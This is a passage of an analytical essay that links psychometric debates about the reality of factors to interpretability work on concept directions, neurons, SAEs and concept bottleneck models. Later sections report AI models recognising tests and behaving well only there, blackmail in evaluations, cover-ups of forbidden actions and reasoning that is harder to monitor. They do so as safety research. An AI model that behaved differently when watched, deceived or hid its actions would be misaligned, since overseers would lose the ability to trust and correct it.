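Suppose there are four processes whose limits vary independently and equally across children, and every Mᵢⱼ is .1. A child whose limit on one process is one unit higher than an otherwise identical child's ends up 1.04 units higher on that process and .13 units higher on each of the other three. These spillovers make every pair of processes correlate at .27. One general factor with a loading of .52 on each process accounts for all the correlations, although no variable in the equations corresponds to it.

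The result still holds if some processes have no effect on each other, or even compete. But if the processes help each other too much, growth never stops. In the four-process case, this happens when M is 1/3 or more. Van der Maas and colleagues present the mechanism as plausible and point to examples of processes that support one another, which is weaker evidence than measuring the whole matrix M in real children.

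We cannot tell these explanations apart using correlations from a single testing session. The statistician David Bartholomew, whom van der Maas and colleagues quote, thought positive correlations were a prima facie case for a common cause but accepted that another mechanism could have produced them. Repeated testing could be more informative. If mutualism is right and two children start with the same reasoning score, the one with the larger vocabulary should later improve faster in reasoning. A theory with only a general ability would have to explain that pattern another way.

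### Gould on reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on factors in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, which means treating a statistical summary as a thing that exists and causes what it summarises. Gould noted that his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies had all risen over the previous ten years. These quantities would therefore correlate strongly and yield a strong first principal component, but nobody would look for an entity behind it.

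Gould's main argument was about rotation. He treated g as the first principal component of a set of tests, an axis through the middle of them. If a psychologist rotates the axes to Thurstone's simple structure, the new axes account for the same amount of information, but the general factor disappears and its variance is spread across verbal, numerical and other abilities. Gould concluded that g could not be a real thing in the head, because it appeared in one mathematical representation and disappeared in another that was equally good.

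Thurstone used rotation to get rid of Spearman's g, then treated his own factors as the mind's primary abilities. Gould thought this repeated Spearman's mistake of treating a factor as a real thing, because Thurstone's axes weren't compulsory either, and the abilities he found depended on the tests he included.

John Carroll, who had devised one of the early formulas for rotation, replied in *Reflections on Stephen Jay Gould's The mismeasure of man (1981)* (1995) that Gould had misunderstood factor analysis. Gould's later opponents treat this as established, as in Quillette's polemic *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019). Carroll's charge seems fair on at least two counts.

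Gould's argument depended heavily on principal components, which are not the same as Spearman's factors. Borsboom (2006) notes that test scores "cause" a principal component score only in the way that they cause their own total, and that a component could not conceivably cause the scores. But Spearman's g was a hypothesis about an unobserved cause, and pointing out that a component is a calculated summary does not refute that hypothesis.

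Rotation also does not remove the variance that the tests share. If the new axes are at right angles, this variance reappears as small loadings of every test on the other factors. If the axes are oblique, it reappears as a correlation between the factors (.47 in the earlier example of four tests), from which a psychologist can extract a second-order general factor. Carroll favoured such a hierarchy, with g at the top. A supporter of Gould could answer that the second-order factor is another summary, and that the correlation between the primary abilities could come from bonds or mutualism. That is true, but the argument then rests on alternative mechanisms rather than rotation.

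Rotation alone shows only that a factor's fit cannot prove it exists, because other axes fit equally well. This is as serious a problem for anyone whose only evidence for g is that it comes out first as for anyone who argues the same way for verbal ability. But equal fit does not show that a factor is unreal. Thurstone could have rotated the three factors from his boxes to any number of other positions with exactly the same fit, yet the boxes still had lengths, widths and heights.

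### What a realist is committed to

Factors are one kind of latent, or unobserved, variable. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that the standard latent variable models make sense only if the latent variable is real, but they accept that a good fit does not show that it is.

They give examples to show that a model can fit data even if the factors in it don't exist. In 1978 Wood had people toss coins and treated the results as answers to test items. The answers agreed perfectly with the Rasch model, a standard model that explains answers by one underlying ability. In another example, a model with five continuous factors implies the same means, variances and correlations as a model with six separate types of people, so those statistics alone can't distinguish the "Big Five" personality traits from a "Big Six" of personality types.

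The possibility of error gives psychologists a reason to be realists about intelligence. Suppose a test ranks John above Jane in intelligence. A psychologist will usually say that the ranking could be mistaken, and can use the model to estimate the probability that it is. But it can be mistaken only if John and Jane have true positions that it gets wrong. Someone who thinks intelligence is only the weighted sum of the scores cannot say the ranking might be mistaken, because John's sum really is higher.

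If a latent variable were only a weighted sum, items a and b would define one variable and items b and c another, so a test containing all three could not measure a single variable. It would also be hard to explain adaptive testing, in which psychologists give people different items and place everyone on the same scale.

Psychologists normally use what Borsboom and colleagues call a reflective model, in which the latent variable explains the answers. In such a model, people agree that they would make good military leaders because they are dominant. In a formative model, the measurements determine the latent variable. Income, education and neighbourhood make up socioeconomic status, so a pay rise raises a person's status. A formative model can be very useful for predicting someone's health without implying that status exists apart from its components.

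This gives Gould's opponents and supporters a clearer choice. A psychologist who thinks of g as a summary can avoid reification by using a formative model or a principal component, but must then stop talking about errors in measuring g and about different tests measuring the same g. Using the ordinary factor model means assuming that there is a thing to measure. That assumption is legitimate as a hypothesis, but treating good fit as confirmation of it is reification.

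Constructivists, who regard latent variables as products of the human mind, might reply that a model can be useful without being true. Borsboom and colleagues answer that this leads to strange results when two models, one with a single latent variable and one with two, fit the same data equally well. If "true" only means "fits", a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one. They admit that a constructivist might find an ingenious way round this. Their argument also concerns what users of the model assume, so it cannot show that any particular factor exists.

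Even if g is real, the general intelligence model does not show that g does anything inside a particular person. Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in intelligence between people may cause differences in their scores. But a person tested once has only one position on the factor, and something that does not vary cannot explain variation. They interpret the claim that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent as meaning only that he scores higher than less intelligent people do. A thousand successful replications of the model in groups of people would not establish that g helped cause Einstein's answers.

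Height is different, because we know how to change it. If we give Einstein platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man, so a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. In 2015 Weinberger objected that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within the person. In a comment titled *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credited Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind the use of these models. If Weinberger is right, a causal reading of g requires considerably more evidence than psychologists have usually offered.

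### Factor score indeterminacy

Even if we accept the factor model, know every loading exactly and agree on the rotation, the model does not determine how much of the factor each person has. Edwin Wilson raised this problem in 1928 in a review of Spearman's *The Abilities of Man*, where he pointed out that several different constructed variables could all serve as g. In 1955, Louis Guttman extended the result to several correlated factors and measured how different the candidates could be. Peeters gives both the history and the construction, which is easiest to follow with a single factor.

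Let ξ be a factor with variance 1. The best estimate that a psychologist can compute from the test scores is a weighted sum of them, ξ̂. If ξ̂ correlates with ξ at ρ, then ξ̂ has variance ρ². The remaining 1 − ρ² of the factor's variance is unrelated to the tests. Now take a random number τ for each person, independent of all the test scores, with mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ², and add it to the estimate:

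ξ′ = ξ̂ + τ

The new scores have variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, as the model requires. They correlate with each test exactly as the factor should, because ξ̂ does and τ is unrelated to the tests. If we subtract the contribution of ξ′ from every test, the remainders are uncorrelated with ξ′ and with each other. The scores therefore satisfy the whole model. So do the scores we get by subtracting the same random numbers:

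ξ″ = ξ̂ − τ

The two sets share ξ̂ and have opposite random parts. Since both have variance 1, their correlation is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

This is the lowest correlation two valid sets can have, because their random parts cannot be more opposed. If the scores are normally distributed, we can also calculate how many people the two sets place on opposite sides of the average.

| Factor variance the tests predict (ρ²) | Lowest correlation between two valid sets (2ρ² − 1) | People on opposite sides of the average |
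|---|---|---|
| .5 | 0 | 50% |
| .7 | .4 | 37% |
| .9 | .8 | 20% |

In the first row, where ρ² is .5, two sets of scores can both fit perfectly and yet be uncorrelated, even though the estimate correlates at .71 with the factor, which many researchers would consider respectable. Below .5, the lowest possible correlation between the two sets is negative. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy* (2023) proposes .5 as a bare minimum for ρ² and .8 or .9 as more reasonable. Even at .9, one person in five could be above average on one valid set of scores and below average on the other.

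Psychologists usually name a factor by looking at its loadings, but the same loadings are compatible with very different factor scores for the same people. Peeters therefore concludes that the loadings do not strictly determine what the factor means.

In 1981, Bartholomew thought the problem was much less serious. In his view, each person has a value on the factor, we do not know it exactly, and we should describe our uncertainty with a probability distribution. If a pupil's estimate is 1.0 and ρ² is .9, her value is normally distributed around 1.0 with a standard deviation of √.1 = .32, so it lies between .38 and 1.62 with 95 percent probability. The random numbers in the construction represent only what we do not know about her and are not part of her intelligence.

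Michael Maraun took the opposite side in a 1996 article, which provoked sharply conflicting commentaries. He held that the different constructions really are different factors, each of which meets every requirement of the model. On this view, it is a mistake to speak of uncertainty about the factor, because the model does not specify a single variable to be uncertain about.

The dispute seems to depend on the realism discussed above. If the pupil already has a true level of ability, the uncertainty about it is ordinary and Bartholomew's interval is the right way to express it. But a factor analysis cannot establish that such a level exists. Borsboom and colleagues make the related point that a Bayesian who assigns probabilities to possible values has already assumed that one of them is correct. If the factor is only whatever satisfies the equations, Maraun is right that many variables do.

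Peeters recommends reporting the uncertainty but does not think this solves the problem. The estimates ξ̂ have variance ρ², but the model requires a variance of 1, so the most plausible scores do not behave like the factor. When ρ² is low, other sets of scores can be nearly as plausible and put the same people in quite different positions.

Peeters also proved that the indeterminacy disappears if and only if the number of variables that fit the model grows without limit. The proof assumes that the number of factors stays finite, that each factor affects a fixed share of the variables, and that its effects on them, relative to their specific variance, do not shrink towards zero. It does not require normal distributions, and the individual loadings can be weak as long as there are enough of them. Piaggio had found in the 1930s that the indeterminate part of g vanishes as more tests are added,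 and Peeters extended this to any number of factors and to all the ways of stating the problem.

If p tests each load .58 on one factor, like those in the six-bond example, ρ² is p/(p + 2). With four tests, ρ² is .67, so two valid sets of scores may correlate at only .33. It takes 8 tests to reach a ρ² of .8 and 18 to reach .9. With 198 tests, ρ² is .99 and any two valid sets correlate at .98 or more. Peeters suggests that the factor model may be unsuitable for traditional behavioural surveys and much better suited to data with very many variables.

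Even with more variables, the factor we measure depends on which tests we add. Suppose ξ′ and ξ″ both fit the original four tests. If we add hundreds of tests that depend on ξ′, the scores will converge on ξ′, and if the new tests depend on ξ″ instead, the scores will converge on ξ″. Both enlarged batteries fit a one-factor model with the original four loadings unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the rotation has already been fixed by some other means. With a large enough battery, we can determine exactly where each person stands on the chosen axes, but not whether those are the right axes.

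### Activations are observed

A probe or an SAE's encoder gives one definite result for each input, so factor score indeterminacy does not affect a simple readout from a neural network. In this respect, a concept direction is more like a principal component than like one of Spearman's factors.

The indeterminacy returns if researchers treat the activations as noisy effects of hidden factors and try to recover the values of those factors. Peeters connects it to variational autoencoders, networks that learn a probability distribution over hidden variables for each input. These networks sometimes show "posterior collapse", in which the distribution for a hidden variable is the same whatever the input. That corresponds to a ρ² of 0, at which two equally valid sets of scores can be exact opposites. SAEs have a related problem. A dictionary usually contains more features than there are activations,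 so many combinations of features could rebuild the same activations. The encoder outputs a single combination only because its training favoured one kind.

A concept can also remain latent when the activations are observed. Borsboom's *Latent variable theory* (2008) treats the difference between observed and latent variables as purely a matter of what we can know. A variable is observed if we can infer it from the data with certainty, and latent if the inference could be wrong. In this sense, the output of a probe labelled "deception" is observed, but whether the model is trying to deceive someone is latent. Peeters's theorem does not guarantee that thousands of activations will remove this uncertainty, because it requires them to fit the factor model and depend on the factor in question.

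The arguments about mechanism largely apply to networks too. Many separate processes that tend to be active together could produce one direction that predicts a label well, just as the total number of bonds predicts every test score, so finding the direction would not show that the network has one mechanism for the concept. Researchers can alter activations along that direction, though, which nobody can do with Einstein's intelligence. This would work like the platform shoes only if the altered activations affected the model in the same way as activations that reach the same value naturally.

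## Concept directions in neural networks as discoveries or as useful descriptions

Psychologists had to argue about factors using only test scores, because they could not see what produced the scores. Interpretability researchers know every operation that turns a network's input into its output, and some of those operations treat certain axes differently from the rest. This gives those who think networks have their own units for researchers to discover an argument that Thurstone lacked. Other researchers regard a concept direction as a description that people choose, and judge it by how well it helps them predict or control a model.

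### More features than dimensions

For several years, directions were the leading candidates for a network's own units. Anthropic's report on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives the two hypotheses behind this idea. One is the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents each meaningful concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space. The activations are then the sum h = Az described earlier, with one direction aₖ and one amount zₖ for each feature, and most of the amounts are zero for any one input.

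The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions chosen at random in such a space typically differ from a right angle by about one degree.

Features stored this way interfere with each other. To read off feature 1, we multiply h by a₁, which gives z₁ plus a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to a₁. For random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/√4096 = 1/64. Twenty other features, each active at strength 1, produce a typical error of √20/64 = .07, which is tolerable. A thousand produce an error of .49, about half the size of the signal. So this kind of storage works only if few features are active at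 a time.

Superposition also seemed to explain why individual neurons were so hard to understand. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it appears to respond to several unrelated features. If features outnumber neurons, many neurons have to help represent several features, and the mixture in any one neuron may be close to arbitrary.

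SAEs were an attempt to undo the mixing. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, that a network has many features but only a few are active at once, and they search for directions that fit it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind today's language models. The median neuron in that model had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the true features of a network. That would have been Thurstone's programme with far better data, since sparsity would determine the axes and people would name them afterwards.

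### Neurons and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its result back to it. In the part of the layer known as the MLP, the step is roughly

h → h + W_out f(W_in h)

The matrix W_in turns the residual stream into one number per neuron. The function f then acts on each number separately, and W_out converts the results into a vector that the layer can add to h. Because f is nonlinear, it breaks the symmetry that made rotation undetectable in the factor model.

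A simple choice of f, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the next layer would receive a different input. We could always describe the neurons' outputs in rotated coordinates, but applying ReLU in those coordinates would change the network's answers.

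Researchers call a set of axes like this a privileged basis. The only linear changes ReLU allows are reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number, which the next matrix can undo. The neuron axes are therefore fixed up to order and units, unlike the axis psychologists use for verbal ability.

The design of the residual stream, by contrast, gives it no privileged basis. Suppose we replace h with Rh everywhere, where R is any rotation. If we also replace W_in with W_inRᵀ and W_out with RW_out, every neuron receives the same number as before, because W_inRᵀRh = W_inh. We can adjust the attention layers, which move information between tokens, in the same way, though normalisation steps need some extra care.

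Training can still favour some axes. In 2023 Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah at Anthropic found that a few coordinates of the residual stream had unusually extreme values, which should not happen if all directions were equivalent. They thought the most plausible cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its steps separately for each coordinate. If the slope is consistently three times as steep in one coordinate as in another, Adam takes steps of about the same size in both, so the weights move diagonally rather than straight down the slope. If we rotate the coordinates until the whole slope lies along one of them, the weights do move straight down it. The path of training therefore depends on the axes even when the finished network's equations do not.

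This shows that an axis can stand out without representing a concept. The extreme coordinates stand out because of how an algorithm scales its steps. The case for treating neurons as meaningful is stronger, since the network computes with them, but that doesn't settle whether a person can say what each one does.

### The case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks a person can usually locate a concept uniquely in a network. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers abandoned neurons because they misread early evidence. Some of that evidence came from a circuit he had found with Chris Olah, which first introduced superposition. In that circuit, a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recover the car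 feature from this mixture. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, whereas 99 to 100 percent of those in the improved version were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. One neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network would divide those kinds among several neurons. If superposition were a response to lack of room, neurons in the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated things. This is good evidence against superposition in that image model, but it may not extend to language models, which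 have many more things to represent.

Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate of how many functions neurons have in a language model, based on audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in modern language models can push in either direction, so he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related functions, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

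These figures depend heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Cammarata counts these as offshoots, but a lower activation threshold or a stricter standard of relatedness would produce a higher count of jobs. The tool for judging context also made mistakes. It used only earlier text, so it failed to detect that some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations anticipated the word "boat". When he considered only strong activations in smaller samples he had examined in more detail, closer to 97 percent of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures.

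Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough guide and thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more. He explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic. But a rater who expects a connection can find one between almost any two topics, much as Armstrong's imaginary analyst found plausible names for whatever factors he got.

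A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reduces that danger by looking at what neurons do. It traces which earlier neurons drove each neuron and how later ones used its output, then groups these circuits into "modes". Two activations of a neuron belong to the same mode if the neuron plays a similar part in the computation, even when the texts look different. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one with overwhelmingly more causal influence than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

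Tigges and colleagues also tested how well a short written description captured a neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions a specific topic such as Colorado. Simulating the neuron's activation on each token is harder. When they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with simulated ones, they repaired 73 percent of the damage that the best possible replacement could have. They could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions did more than summarise known examples.

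*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, provided independent support. It examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about the Gospel writer and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its inputs look unrelated, but its output is the same. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

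### Replies to the neuron view

Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. In a published reply to Cammarata, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

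The reply also questions the 92.2 percent figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one subnetwork that handles every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under the original rule, rather than 7.8 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router's sorting of tokens. The reply shows that a network made entirely of readable neurons could still be very hard to read, because a person would have to combine hundreds of thousands of them to account for a single word. It does not test the claim that 90 percent of poles have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

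A week before Anthropic announced its change of priorities, Linsefors (2026) proposed a way to reconcile the two older pictures in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects features to be compressed into superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that computing with superposed features everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream has much more need for compression. This seems plausible because each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, and an MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. These vectors therefore cannot all be at right angles, even if each neuron represents only one feature.

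Her distinction matters for concept directions because researchers usually fit probes and steering vectors to the residual stream, where the architecture favours no axes. The neurons can supply directions there, since each one adds a vector to the stream. But finding a neuron that cleanly represents Colorado does not imply that there is one for deception. A network may build what people call deception out of many neurons, each with an intelligible function, and have no single unit for it.

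### Directions as tools

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks with observable results. Nanda and colleagues explained that more capable models now show behaviour worth studying directly, that most existing techniques struggle with that behaviour, and that ambitious reverse engineering had progressed less than they had hoped.

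The team's work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024, was particularly discouraging. They first tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. Accuracy improved, but no one could say how much was enough or what a given improvement made possible. They learned more when they tried to use the features. They had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable SAE features would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. A realist might have made the same prediction, since a classifier that uses the network's true units should depend less on accidents of the training examples. The failure is indirect evidence that those SAE features are not the true units.

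The team still found SAEs useful for noticing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. In a talk that same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs do well when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but that simple probes and steering vectors beat them when researchers already have a concept to detect or change. An auditor who wants to monitor deception is usually in the second situation.

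Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This didn't require a full account of how the model recognised tests. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

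This is a persuasive case for directions as tools, but it also shows why it still matters what a direction represents. The model may never have misbehaved on its own, and the vector may have contained something related to misalignment that caused the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility and doubt that it happened. They also mention that several steering vectors completely stopped the model from talking about being tested without making it resort to blackmail. All of these vectors succeeded on one measure of awareness but led to different conclusions about the model, so success on that measure cannot show which of them removed the awareness.

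Pragmatists have a good answer to the charge of reification. An auditor could treat a deception readout the way psychologists treat socioeconomic status, as a predictive index, in this case of deceptive behaviour. The index can still be wrong, because whether a model misled someone is a fact about what it did, and investigators can sometimes establish that fact without using any direction. The difficulty arises when nobody can check the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but fail to catch strategic deception. A direction that the network uses to deceive people might carry over to new cases, but there is no reason to expect this of a direction that is merely useful.

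Researchers can also judge neurons by how useful they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons outperformed keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. So the units that the architecture singles out are not always the best tools, which is unsurprising when the target is a category like "harmful" that people defined for their own purposes.

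Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

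Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting activations have become more urgent. One reason is that people investigating real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, want to know what a model was thinking when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. Another is that models increasingly complete tasks without writing out their reasoning, so researchers may soon catch fewer problems by reading it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

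Neither announcement settles whether features are real, since a team could believe that every network has one correct decomposition and still decide that finding it would take too long to help. Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and say that it should continue. They describe networks as having some legible structure that explains the main aspects of behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affects performance. Cammarata would expect much of that tail to become legible with better tools. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what safety work needs now, and if anything they make it more important to know what a readout measures.

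### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to several questions that researchers can investigate separately.

- Do reasonable assumptions leave only one set of axes? The neuron-by-neuron function does most of this work inside an MLP. In the residual stream, researchers have to add an assumption such as sparsity, which a realist takes to be a fact about the network and a pragmatist may regard as a convenient choice.
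- Can human labels pick out a direction? Cammarata's percentages depend on what people accept as one job, and a steering vector depends on which prompts someone chose to contrast. A pragmatist can live with several directions for one label as long as they agree on the cases that matter.
- If someone trains the network or the SAE again from a different random start, do the same units come back? A realist has reason to expect at least some of them to. For a user of probes, it may be enough that a new probe works on the new model.
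- Does intervention favour one direction over its rivals? Both sides rely on changing activations and watching what happens. They differ over whether a successful change identifies the network's own variable or only a convenient handle on its behaviour.
- How much does the leftover matter? Nanda and colleagues are willing to ignore the messy heuristics or put limits on their effect. That may be reasonable for explaining why a model usually behaves as it does, but it is riskier for an auditor looking for rare behaviour, which could depend on exactly the part that nobody has named.

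## Training models to work through named concepts

Factor analysts and interpretability researchers usually look for axes in an existing table of test scores or a trained network. Model developers can instead assign each concept a place in the network before training. If one number inside the network has to match people's labels for "webbed feet" and another has to match their labels for "flat bill", rotating the two would make both fit worse. The labels therefore fix the axes, as Thurstone had hoped simple structure would.

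Koh and colleagues introduced the standard design, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. It reaches its answer in two steps:

x → c → y

The input x might be a photograph of a bird. A neural network gives it a score between 0 and 1 for each concept on a list that people wrote in advance. A simple function, originally a weighted sum, then turns these scores, c, into the prediction y, such as the bird's species.

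The training photographs need labels for the concepts as well as the species, because training reduces two losses. The concept loss is high when the scores disagree with the concept labels, and the prediction loss is high when the model gets the species wrong.

Suppose a model computes 3 × (webbed feet) + 2 × (flat bill) − 3 and answers "duck" if the total is positive. Shown a duck standing in long grass, it scores webbed feet at 0.2 and flat bill at 0.9. The total is −0.6, so it doesn't answer "duck". A person who can see the feet raises the webbed feet score to 0.95, which brings the total to 1.65 and changes the answer to "duck". Anyone can read from the formula how much webbed feet count, and the person could correct the score without searching the network for a direction that represents them.

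### Leakage

The concept loss requires each score to predict its concept, but it does not stop the score from carrying other information. Researchers call this leakage.

A model might have webbed feet as its only concept and have to tell ducks from gulls, which both have them. If its score reflected only whether a bird has webbed feet, the model would have to guess, and with equal numbers of each bird its prediction loss would be ln 2 = .69 per photograph. But the model could score webbed feet at .90 for every duck and .99 for every gull. Compared with scoring every bird at .99, this raises the average concept loss by only .05, and it can bring the prediction loss close to zero. Training that weights the two losses equally will therefore favour leaking the type of bird through the concept score. A person who inspected the scores would see high values for birds that do have webbed feet, and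 would have no reason to suspect that the scores also encode the type of bird.

Leakage also spoils corrections. The network computes each score by squashing an unbounded internal value into the range from 0 to 1, so a score of exactly 1 would require an infinite value. Designers therefore replace a corrected "yes" with the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training, and a corrected "no" with the 5th. In the example, the 95th percentile is .99. If the model scores a duck's feet too low and someone corrects the score to .99, the model will classify the duck as a gull.

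*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage results from the design. The usual training objective doesn't limit what a component may encode, so in the worst case a single component could encode the whole input and still predict its concept perfectly.

Their remedy adds a third term to the training objective, which penalises

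I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

This is the information that component Zⱼ contains about the input X beyond what the concept Cⱼ already determines. They cannot compute it directly, so they penalise a quantity that is easier to compute. For a yes-or-no concept, they add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the internal value and train the network to keep that value near 3 when the label is "yes" and near −3 when it is "no". The penalty is half the value's squared distance from its target, multiplied by a weight γ.

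With this penalty, ducks and gulls should both end up at 3. To tell them apart reliably despite the noise, the model would have to place them about four units apart, such as at 1 and 5. That would add a penalty of 2γ per photograph and reduce the prediction loss by at most .69. A smaller gap adds less penalty but also reduces the prediction loss by less, and when γ is 1, no gap lowers the total loss. Corrections also become simpler, because 3 and −3 are the values the rest of the model was trained on.

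Almudévar and colleagues report that their models respond better to corrections than existing alternatives. An older and cruder method rounds each score to 0 or 1 before the model uses it, which removes the difference between .90 and .99. With either method, a model whose only concept is webbed feet can no longer tell a duck from a gull, because leakage had been making up for a concept missing from the list.

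### Incomplete lists

Most lists of concepts leave out something the task needs. People may not know which concepts matter, and labelling thousands of examples for each one is expensive. Designers who want accurate predictions therefore often add a residual channel, a set of unlabelled variables that carries other useful information from the input to the prediction.

Correcting a named concept has less effect the more the model relies on its residual channel. For example, the model might again miss a duck's webbed feet while its residual variables also encode evidence against them. If a person corrects the webbed-feet score, the residual variables don't change, so the model may still give the same wrong answer.

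Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by having the model learn how the residual variables vary together with the named concepts. It treats all of them as jointly normally distributed. When someone changes the concept values from μ_c to z_c, the model moves the expected residual values from μ_r to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

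where Σ_cc holds the variances and covariances of the concepts, and Σ_rc the covariances between residual variables and concepts. With one concept and one residual variable, each with variance 1 and a covariance of .6, a correction that raises the concept's value by 4 raises the residual by 2.4. If the covariance is 0, the residual does not move. An additional loss penalises wrong answers that the model gives after it has received the true value of every concept, which discourages it from ignoring corrections.

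They tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species and 50 kinds of animal. To create incomplete lists, they cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and the animal concepts from 85 to 9. Their models predicted more accurately than competing designs when concepts were missing, and corrections still worked.

This makes the residual more responsive to corrections, but no easier to interpret. A correction to webbed feet can change a residual variable only if that variable contains information related to webbed feet, so the concept is no longer confined to its assigned place. The update also relies on which features usually occur together in the training data. That is reasonable when the model has misread a typical bird, but it could introduce errors when someone makes a correction because the bird is unusual.

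Marcou and colleagues want residual variables that are neither independent of the concepts nor copies of them. They also cite Espinosa Zarlenga's distinction between harmful leakage and benign leakage, which helps prediction without making corrections less effective. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to let people correct a model, but an auditor who wants a low score to rule something out would need a stricter standard.

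### Steerling-8B

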